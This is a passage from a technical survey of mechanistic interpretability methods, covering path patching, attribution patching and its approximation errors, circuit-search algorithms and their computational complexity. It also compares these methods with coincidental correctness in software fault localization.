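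Changing a variable in a debugger usually affects every later line that reads it. The equivalent of path patching in the summing program would be to change y only for line 6, while line 7 still reads the original value.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream, becomes

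output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally all four copies are equal. To patch a path, the researcher gives its copy the contrast input. For a numerical example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input, with x = 1 on the behavior prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt:

| Patched | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | |
| f₀ on both its paths (x₁ and x₃) | 2 | 10 |
| Only the path from f₀ through f₁ (x₃) | 4 | 8 |
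| Only the path from f₀ straight to the output (x₁) | 10 | 2 |

Most of f₀'s effect goes through f₁, but patching the whole component would not reveal this. The number of paths doubles with every layer of this kind, so in practice researchers test the groups of paths included in their hypothesis.

Path patching can show that a plausible hypothesis is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". On the standard account, an early head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses these records to find what followed the current token last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28% of the later heads' effect on prediction error. Adding paths in which the early heads process the same token again raised this to 49%. The account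 identified important heads, but even the corrected version left about half of the effect unexplained.

### Choosing the replacement value

The size of an effect depends on what replaces the original activation. Common replacements are zero, the component's average over many prompts, and its value on a contrast prompt. Suppose a score is the sum of two heads' outputs. Head X outputs 10 on the behavior prompt, 9 on the contrast prompt and 9.5 on average. Head Y outputs 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

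| Replacement | Effect of X | Effect of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contrast prompt | 1 | 2 |

Replacement with zero ranks X far above Y because X always writes a large number. The other two replacements rank Y higher because Y responds more to the difference between prompts.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over their contrast prompts. They avoided zeros because later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of using zeros noisy. They did not average over the name-task sentences because that average would still carry the information that a name is repeated.

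Patching from a contrast prompt is more selective because it can find only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If the contrast prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer changes to "John" but is still the second name. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the S-Inhibition Heads mostly signal position, roughly "don't attend to the first name". That signal would be nearly the same on both prompts, so patching these heads should have little effect, even if the model relies on them heavily.

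In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, patching detected one of the three Name Mover Heads when they changed only the repeated name, but almost every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

Zhang and Nanda also rechecked a well-known result about where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, stores facts. Earlier work had added random noise to the embedding of a subject such as "the Eiffel Tower", then restored activations to see which ones brought back the right city. The effect peaked in the MLP layers around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another landmark instead of adding noise, the clear peak disappeared. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They conclude that the original result depends on the noise, but not that it was wrong.

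Researchers face the same choice when they test a finished circuit by replacing everything outside it, and Seth and colleagues report that the choice can change which discovery method looks best.

### Activations outside their normal range

A patched run mixes activations from two sources, and perhaps no prompt would produce that mixture. I think this is the network form of the confounding that Sumner and Zhang found in programs, where copying one variable made the program take a branch that neither original run had taken. In a network, later components receive an unfamiliar input, and their response may provide little information about how the network processes either prompt.

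The clearest evidence comes from adding noise to prompts. On ordinary name-task prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Mover Heads place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Changing the repeated name swaps the roles of the two names, whereas adding noise to it leaves the heads dividing their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovers the full logit difference when the contrast prompt is a real sentence (a normalized effect of 1.04), but only about half of it (0.49) when the contrast is noise. Under noise, head 0.10, which helps the model by detecting repeated names, appeared to make it worse. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the idea that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information.

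One reply is to use ordinary sentences as contrast prompts, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, and as Heimersheim and Nanda do too. Every copied activation then comes from a run that could occur in normal use. Zeller defended copying program state similarly. This helps, but two values that are each normal can still conflict, as they did in `tar` when the search copied a return code without the variable that explained it.

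Researchers can also replace whole activations instead of just a direction trained to have an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with trained directions. An attention weight of 1% becomes large only if the underlying score rises by about log(100), or 4.6. A trained direction can raise the score that much even when replacing the whole activation would not, so it can switch on attention that plays no part in the difference between the prompts.

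A third option is to stop the rest of the network from reacting to a patch. Path patching holds the other heads fixed, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold randomly chosen later components at their original values so that these cannot compensate. Like Sumner and Zhang's restrictions on branches, this can help explain why two runs differed, but it doesn't predict how the network would behave if everything else could respond.

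### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers separately takes 156 runs per pair of prompts, which is manageable. Patching each of its 32,000 edges would take 32,000 runs, and patching each neuron in just one MLP layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B would take 14,336. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once.

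Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change from its behavior value to its contrast value. If M is smooth, then

M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each entry of a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

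estimated change = δ · ∇M(a)

If a component's activation changes from (2, 1) to (0, 3), the difference δ is (−2, 2). With a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the estimate is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the total is three passes regardless of the number of components. The resulting estimate is the same attribution score used earlier to rank features, applied to any component.

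### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the network responds to a large change as it does to a tiny one. Attention often violates this assumption. Suppose a head can attend to either "Mary" or "John", its weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for some score s, and the logit difference is four times that weight. The score is 6 on the behavior prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, so the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5.

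| Method | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −1.99 |
| Gradient at the behavior prompt (s = 6) | −0.06 |
| Gradient at the contrast prompt (s = 0) | −6.00 |
| Average of the gradients at s = 1, 3 and 5 | −1.99 |

At s = 6 the weight is saturated, so a slightly lower score would hardly change it. The gradient is therefore close to zero, and the estimate is more than 30 times too small. At s = 0 the weight is most sensitive to the score, and the estimate is three times too large. Gradient estimates would be even worse for a program, because a small change to a variable in an `if` condition usually has no effect.

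Cancellation can hide a component even when the gradients are only moderately wrong. Suppose patching a component lowers the logit difference by 3 directly and raises it by 1 through a later head, so the true change is −2. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but puts the indirect effect at 2.9, the estimated total is −0.1, and the component drops out of the ranking.

Scores can also cancel when a method sums them across token positions. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges in GPT-2 small for the name task in two ways, once by summing signed scores, which lets positive and negative scores at different positions cancel, and once by summing absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of the data changed the top 1% by only 3.9%. The signed contributions in NNSlicer can cancel in the same way.

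AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. When a patch changes a query or key, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens after the head. In the example above, it would calculate the fall from 0.998 to 0.5 directly. To make direct and indirect effects less likely to cancel, it repeats the backward pass, each time removing the gradient through a different layer.

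### Gradients for edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the same shortcut for connections. For an edge from component u to component v, Haklay and colleagues write the score as

(u's output on the contrast prompt − u's output on the behavior prompt) · (gradient at v's input)

Since v's input is a sum that includes u's output, replacing u's output on this edge alone changes the input by exactly the difference in the formula. The formula approximates how v and everything after it respond to that change. Seth and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. Three passes are again enough for all the edges.

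EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average of the gradients at m points on a straight line between the contrast and behavior activations, as in the last row of the saturation example. This takes about m times as much compute. The name comes from integrated gradients, an older method for explaining image classifiers. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their toolkit. To limit compute, it moves all components along the line together, so its gradients come from a network in which everything has partly changed. Moving one component at a time would be closer to the real patch, but Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model.

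Most of a straight path may also lie where the gradients are saturated. EAP-GP therefore builds its path step by step, starting at the behavior prompt and moving at each step in the direction that brings the output closer to the contrast prompt's output. This takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

### How close the estimates come

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects in each case and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It went from 7% to 69%. These are some of the results, along with a correction that adds the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ, either once or in five smaller steps:

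| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The estimates are fairly good on the name task but poor on facts, where even methods that use more compute leave large errors. Integrated gradients with ten steps left an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, patching changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse.

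When deciding which heads belong in a circuit, ranking them correctly may matter more than estimating their effects precisely. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest on the name task. But it can badly misplace individual heads. Exact patching ranked seventh head 4.11, which helps detect the repeated name. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

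Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched component's own activation function was almost unrelated to the error, and using it as a correction made the estimates much worse. They suggest dividing the second-order term by the first-order estimate and checking any component whose ratio exceeds 0.3. Head 4.11 had a ratio of 1.32. In Pythia-410M, this test flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

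Another approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that many estimates on a single prompt were wrong in the same direction. Their method patches a small sample, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimated effects. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Errors also tend to recur across prompts, but corrections learned from earlier prompts are less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

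### Learning a ranking directly

All of these methods estimate what happens when one component or edge changes, although a circuit is a set. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train the scores so that the top-ranked components work well together at any circuit size. Each component starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method:

1. Picks a random pair of prompts and a random number k of components to keep.
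2. Turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Runs the behavior prompt, blending each component's output with its contrast value according to its weight. A weight of 1 keeps the output and a weight of 0 replaces it.
4. Measures how well the network still gives the original answer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

To get the weights, the method adds the same constant to every score and applies 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to each result. It chooses the constant so that the weights sum to k. For three components with scores 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Every weight rises with k, so the smaller circuits fit inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

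The method starts close to the gradient estimates. Arora and colleagues prove that its first gradient is a version of the attribution score, shifted so that the scores average zero and computed with the components already blended. The first update, averaged over the random choice of k, corresponds to a form of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores reflect how components behave in combination. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for circuit discovery, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

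On that benchmark's tasks, the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed with Matryoshka Attribution about attention heads but disagreed about MLP layers. Exact patching gave a ranking closer to the learned one, which suggests that the gradients caused the disagreement. A high learned score means that a component is worth keeping early as the circuit grows, whereas a patching effect is the change in the logit difference from replacing that component alone. Training also uses blended activations, which might not occur on either prompt, so Arora and colleagues test the finished ranking with each component either fully kept or fully replaced.

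## Searching for a set of components: the combinatorial problem

A circuit is a set of components, and a network has too many possible sets to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. About 770 trillion of these contain exactly ten heads, and testing them at a thousand per second would take 24,000 years. The number of possible sets of the network's 32,000 edges has more than 9,600 digits.

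Scoring each component separately avoids the combinatorial problem, but the highest-scoring components may not reproduce the behavior together. Only testing a whole set can show whether it reproduces the behavior, and there are too many sets to test them all, so a search method has to choose a few.

### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full computational graph and deletes edges as long as the output hardly changes:

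1. Put the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn and replace the value each one carries with its value from the contrast prompt.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the full network. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If this replacement raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

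Step 4 tests only the increase from the latest deletion, so small increases can add up. With τ at 0.01, a hundred deletions that each add 0.009 would all be accepted, though together they add 0.9.

The result can also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, and in one of their experiments a different order changed the results.

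ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Its results were less consistent on two tiny transformers with known algorithms, where it did poorly when it used contrast values but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

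Like ACDC, delta debugging and ORBS delete parts and test the result, but they go back over what remains until they can delete nothing more. ACDC makes a single pass, so its circuits may not even be 1-minimal. Suppose head A prevents a later head, C, from reading an irrelevant signal from head B. Deleting the edge from A to C lets the signal through, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC then deletes the edge from B to C, the edge from A to C is no longer needed, but ACDC doesn't test it again.

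Testing edges one by one is slow. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviors of GPT-2 small, and each run took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes. The name task took 11,918 passes and left 211 edges. The pass counts are below 32,000, presumably because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges needs no further tests.

Deleting edges in larger groups first, as delta debugging does, might be faster. MacIver warns in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* that delta debugging can need twice as many tests as one-by-one deletion when little can be removed. That warning may not apply to the name task, where ACDC removed more than 99% of the edges. MacIver's method deletes one item and, if that works, tries deleting larger and larger stretches around it. This could save many passes through the network if the unnecessary edges were next to each other in the list, and sorting the edges by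 attribution score would probably bring most of them together.

### What a halving search would cost

In the best case, delta debugging isolates s causes among k differences in about 2s log₂ k tests. Each cause takes log₂ k halvings, with up to two tests per halving. Applied to network components, the formula gives:

| Components | Number that matter | Halving search | Testing each one once |
|---|---|---|---|
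| 144 heads | 10 | 143 | 144 |
| 144 heads | 26 | 373 | 144 |
| 1,024 heads | 10 | 200 | 1,024 |
| 32,000 edges | 211 | 6,316 | 32,000 |
| 32,000 edges | 1,041 | 31,159 | 32,000 |

If ten heads in GPT-2 small are relevant, a halving search saves no tests over patching each head once. If 26 are relevant, the number Wang and colleagues found for the name task, it takes more than twice as many tests. A halving search over edges also saves almost nothing if the circuit has 1,041 of them, the number Conmy and colleagues count in the hand-found version. Patching one by one also measures the size of every effect, which a halving search does not.

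Larger models are more promising. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and finding ten of them would take about a fifth as many tests. Ten may be realistic, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports that circuits for particular capabilities had 3 to 11 heads across an eightfold range of model sizes.

No search based on pass-or-fail tests can do much better. Each result at best halves the remaining possibilities, so picking out one of 770 trillion sets takes at least 50 tests. For ten heads among 1,024, the minimum is 79. A graded result, such as a change in accuracy, can provide more information per test.

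### Testing random groups of heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use graded results in this way. They set the outputs of a random group of heads to zero, measure the model's accuracy on a task, and repeat this with other groups. They then fit the equation

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads + error

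using Lasso, a form of regression that sets most of the effects to exactly zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects add up, the number of tests needed grows roughly as s log(k/s), much as in a halving search.

On school mathematics problems, they compared this method with one-by-one testing in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Evaluations | Accuracy lost by removing the five chosen heads |
|---|---|---|
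| Find the worst head to lose, remove it, test all the others again | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| Test each head once and take the top five | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Random groups | 100 | 48.4 points |

Across three random seeds, the loss with 100 evaluations averaged 40.6 points, so the figure in the table was somewhat lucky. Removing the heads lowered scores on general language tasks by only about one point.

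The method is better at damaging a capability than at identifying the heads responsible for it. With 100 evaluations, it found on average one of the top two heads in the ranking from one-by-one testing, and a third of the top five. Two heads account for most of the loss, which may be why the rest of the list is unstable. The heads are also not a complete circuit, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others.

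Allowing for interactions between heads makes the search take more evaluations. ProxySPEX, a related method that estimates these interactions, needed 500 evaluations on 96 heads to match what the simpler method achieved with 300 evaluations on all 1,024.

*DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses delta debugging to shrink neural networks for a different purpose, finding bugs in verifiers. When two verifiers give conflicting results for a network, the tool simplifies it step by step, keeping each change only if the conflict remains. This made the networks 96.8% smaller on average. But some steps merge layers and compute new weights, so the result is not a subset of the original components. The simplification also preserves the verifier's mistake rather than the network's behavior.

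### Heads that work against the answer

A group test can miss components whose effects cancel. If one head raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the difference unchanged, and a halving search would discard both. The name task has heads of both kinds, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 are two that lower the difference.

Such heads also violate monotony, which for circuits means that adding components to a set that reproduces the behavior never spoils the result. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3, made up of three heads:

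| Heads kept | Logit difference | Within 0.5 of the full network? |
|---|---|---|
| A (+3), B (+1) and C (−1) | 3 | yes |
| A and B | 4 | no |
| A and C | 2 | no |
| B and C | 0 | no |
| A | 3 | yes |

Removing any one head from the full set breaks the match, so a search that removes one head at a time stops with all three. The set is 1-minimal, yet A alone would be enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that networks can have any number of these cancelling pairs. With 50 pairs, the search would keep 101 components, although one would be enough. Delta debugging tries removing larger groups, but it would remove these heads only if it happened to try a group whose effects cancel out.

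Requiring only that a circuit reach a high logit difference can avoid this problem but create another. Removing C then improves the score, so the search discards it, and the smaller circuit leaves out something the model does. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, ACDC never recovered the name task's opposing heads when it used the logit difference. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

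Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component a equals x₂, b and c both equal x₁, d and e both equal x₁ XOR x₂, and f is always 0. Because b cancels c and d cancels e, the output is x₂.

| Kind of circuit | What it guarantees | Example | Tests needed for 144 heads |
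|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | all six | 8 |
| Locally minimal (1-minimal) | No single component can go | a, b, c | up to 10,440 |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | b, d | 144 if monotony holds |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | a | up to 2¹⁴⁴ |

Under monotony, a single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. If removing a component breaks a large circuit, removing it from any smaller circuit inside the large one also breaks the smaller one, so the search does not need to test that component again.

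### Which searches are hard

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the problem, an algorithm that finds small circuits quickly is unlikely to exist. They study networks of fully connected layers, like the MLP layers in a transformer, and treat each neuron as a component.

Many of the problems are NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but that a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no such method. These are some of the results:

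| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer on one input | NP-complete |
| Do the same for all possible inputs | Believed to be harder still |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the answer on one input | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons to patch so that the network gives another input's answer | NP-complete |
| Count the circuits that give the network's answer | At least as hard as finding one |
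| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Fast |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Fast |

The search is no easier in general for shallow networks. Even when the circuit is small, the search time probably can't be limited to a fixed power of the network's size. The size problems also remain intractable if we accept a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the smallest.

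The last row of the table is essentially the problem that spectrum-based localization addresses, and it is easy because each neuron can be checked separately. Testing whether a behavior persists after removing any combination of neurons from a small chosen group is also manageable, because a group of ten has only 1,024 combinations.

The quasi-minimal search is a form of bisection. It lists the k components in some order and removes the first half. If the behavior survives, it removes more of the list, and otherwise it restores some of what it removed. After about log₂ k tests, it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the behavior. This works without monotonicity, because the full network has the behavior and the empty one doesn't, so there must be such a point between them. But the circuit can be very large, and if the first component in the list is indispensable, the search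 returns the whole network.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC works as well as it does because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this also explains why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts. Their proofs concern the worst case, so circuits might be easier to find in trained networks, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also point out that any NP-complete version of the problem can be translated into a satisfiability problem, and programs for solving these often work well in practice.

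Software engineers face much the same limit. MacIver notes that finding the smallest failing input usually takes an exponential search, but that a reducer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A few unnecessary characters in an input waste little of a programmer's time. Unnecessary components in a circuit are a bigger problem because a reader may mistake them for part of the mechanism the circuit is supposed to explain.

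### Proving that a circuit is faithful and minimal

Most circuit searches test a limited number of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to check every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use the verifier to check that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A second version fixes the input and lets the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that some input in the region would produce.

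The search then removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The networks include classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). Except for MNIST, the components are filters, each of which responds to one pattern across an image.

| Network | Components | Kept, all inputs in region | Time | Kept, all outside values | Time |
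|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 7 | 3 min | 5 | 3 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 16 | 10 min | 17 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 30 | 17 min | 34 | 48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 19 | 50 min | 66 | 90 min |

Searches that tested only sample images took less than a second and found circuits of similar size, but only 10% to 47% of those circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole input region. The proofs therefore catch failures that sampling misses. They don't always produce a useful circuit, though, since the second CIFAR-10 circuit keeps 66 of 72 filters. The method is also far from working on language models, because verifiers can handle moderately large image classifiers but transformers remain a major challenge.

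Hadad and colleagues need monotonicity to guarantee subset-minimality, and they prove that it holds under two conditions. First, the circuit must stay within the tolerance for every input in a region while the components outside the circuit take values from any input in the same region or a larger one. Second, mixing those components' values from two of these inputs must give a combination that a single input could produce.

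A component added to the circuit takes its real value instead of a replacement. That value was already one of the replacements the circuit had to tolerate, so the output stays within the limit. However, the condition on mixtures is strict. Two neurons that always have the same value violate it, because no input can make one high and the other low.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. For example, if {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, a faithful circuit needs A and either B or C, so it has at least two components. On MNIST, they tested groups of up to three neurons, and some of the circuits from the one-by-one search had exactly the minimum size that the blocking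 sets implied. There are at most 4,991 such groups among the 31 neurons, but there would be nearly 500,000 among 144 heads.

### Learning which components to keep

Another way to avoid testing sets one by one is to give each component an adjustable weight and train all the weights together, as Matryoshka attribution does. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns weights for edges in this way. So does IBCircuit, which Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply to either heads or edges. For a head with output h, the method substitutes

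λh + (1 − λ) × noise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise has the same average and spread as the head's usual output. Training keeps the network's predictions close to the original while penalizing the information that passes through. The components with the highest λ form the circuit. Because the method uses noise, it needs no contrast prompts to find the circuit.

On the name task, IBCircuit agreed better with the hand-found circuit than ACDC did. On the task with years, it was worse than ACDC at choosing small sets of heads but better at choosing edges. Bian and colleagues also tried it on GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges, IBCircuit's circuits gave a higher logit difference than those from edge attribution patching. At most of these sizes, the circuits leave out more than 97% of the model's edges, but they still have about as many edges as all of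 GPT-2 small.

Training a mask adjusts the weights on all components together, so it can in principle discard a pair of components whose effects cancel, which one-by-one deletion would keep. But it doesn't guarantee a minimal set, and the final cutoff turns the graded weights into keep-or-discard choices that were not tested during training.

Khadka trained a separate program, MechRL, to choose which edges to delete. It first uses EAP-IG scores to narrow GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges to 3,000. At each step it can delete 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, delete every edge that leaves a single component, or stop. One forward pass then measures how closely the remaining circuit matches the full network. The program receives a reward for smaller circuits and a large penalty if the match falls below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviors and tested it on seven others.

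The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. EAP-IG here means adding edges according to their scores, which takes no further passes once the scores are available.

| Behavior | ACDC edges | ACDC passes | EAP-IG edges | MechRL edges | MechRL passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Years | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
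| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 | 2,551 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 | 2,446 |

MechRL's searches use fewer passes than ACDC's but find larger circuits. Its initial training took about 600,000 passes, and at the average saving over Khadka's ten behaviors, it would have to find circuits for about 100 behaviors to offset that. It also needed about 40,000 passes of extra training each for multiple choice and the syllogism, far more than ACDC used. So Khadka doesn't claim that MechRL saves computation overall, only that a program can learn a search procedure that transfers to new behaviors.

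### Testing every set

For a small enough network, a researcher can test every set. TaxiNet's eight filters form 256 sets. One-by-one deletion took about 22 seconds per proof, so checking all 256 would take less than two hours. The MNIST network's 31 neurons form more than two billion sets, and proofs for all of them would take over 1,300 years. Using ordinary runs instead of proofs, at a thousand sets per second, the search would take 25 days, but ten more neurons would increase that to 70 years.

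## Coincidental correctness and self-repair

Spectra and patching both rely on changes in the output, so they can mislead when a part of the system matters but the output stays the same.

### Reaching, infecting, propagating

A defect causes a failure only if a run executes the defective code, the code makes the program's state incorrect, and the error propagates to the output. A test that executes the defective code and still passes is coincidentally correct.

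Abou Assi and colleagues distinguish two forms of coincidental correctness. In the weak form, the defective code runs but produces the same state as correct code would. For example, in the median function's test 3, 3, 5, line 6 assigns y instead of x, but both are 3. In the strong form, the state becomes wrong but the output is still correct. For example, when `sample` runs on 9 8 7, it sorts an extra value but never prints it.

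Infections disappear when later statements discard information. If `x` should be 1 but is 4, the statement `y = x % 3` sets `y` to 1 either way. A condition such as `x >= 3` discards even more, since it reduces every number to true or false.

To find out how common this is, Abou Assi and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java libraries. For each bug, students wrote one check that detected when a test reached the defect and another that detected when the program's state differed from what the corrected code would have produced. Two of the researchers then reviewed every check.

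| Kind of test | Number | Per failing test | Per failing test, without Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 930 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong coincidental correctness | 35,466 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Weak coincidental correctness | 56,274 | 60.5 | 8.3 |

One library, Closure, accounts for most of these tests. Its tests run 734 methods on average, so many of them reach a defect while testing something else. But the pattern holds without Closure. Among tests that entered the method containing the defect, 30% were strong cases and 47% were weak ones.

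Infections that disappeared had usually passed through more code than those that caused failures, including more conditions and modulo operations. In nine defective versions of two other Java programs, the infection was always still present when the defective function ended, and disappeared later. Abou Assi and colleagues also cite a study in which most dynamic dependences carried no measurable information, which may help explain why dynamic slices include so many statements that made no difference.

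### What this does to a spectrum

A coincidentally correct test counts as evidence that the defective line is harmless. In the median function, removing the test with inputs 3, 3, 5 raises the defective line's Tarantula score from 0.833 to 1.0. With the numbers found in Defects4J, the effect could be much larger. If one failing test and 99 coincidentally correct ones run the defective line, its Ochiai score is 1/√100, or 0.1. A correct line that runs in the failing test and only 49 passing ones scores 0.14, so it ranks higher.

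*Mitigating the Effect of Coincidental Correctness in Spectrum Based Fault Localization* (Bandyopadhyay, 2013) cites an experiment on a program called `space`. As the share of coincidentally correct tests rose from 0% to 60%, the share of defects that Tarantula placed in the top 5% of statements fell from 90% to 25%.

The obvious remedy is to stop counting these tests as ordinary passes, but they are hard to identify before the defect has been found. Tools therefore look for passing tests that run much the same code as the failing ones. Masri and colleagues clustered the tests by their spectra. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) describes a classifier that compares the execution sequences of passing and failing tests.

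A tool must then decide what to do with the tests it identifies. Suppose the defective line runs in the only failing test and in two coincidentally correct ones. A correct line runs in the failing test and in one of those two, and the remaining passing tests run neither line. The Ochiai scores are:

| Treatment of the two tests | Defective line | Correct line |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 0.58 | 0.71 |
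| Drop them | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count them as failures | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Bandyopadhyay points out that dropping the coincidentally correct tests leaves the defective line in a tie. Relabeling them as failures puts that line first, because their having run it then counts as evidence against it. Bandyopadhyay's own ranking similarly treats a statement as more suspicious if more failing and coincidentally correct tests run it. But wrongly identifying a test as coincidentally correct does more harm with relabeling than with dropping, since a genuine pass then counts as evidence against every line it ran.

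In Bandyopadhyay's experiments, correcting for coincidentally correct tests improved fault localization. The improvement grew with the share of passing tests that were coincidentally correct, but it disappeared when most of them were, presumably because too few genuine passes remained for comparison.

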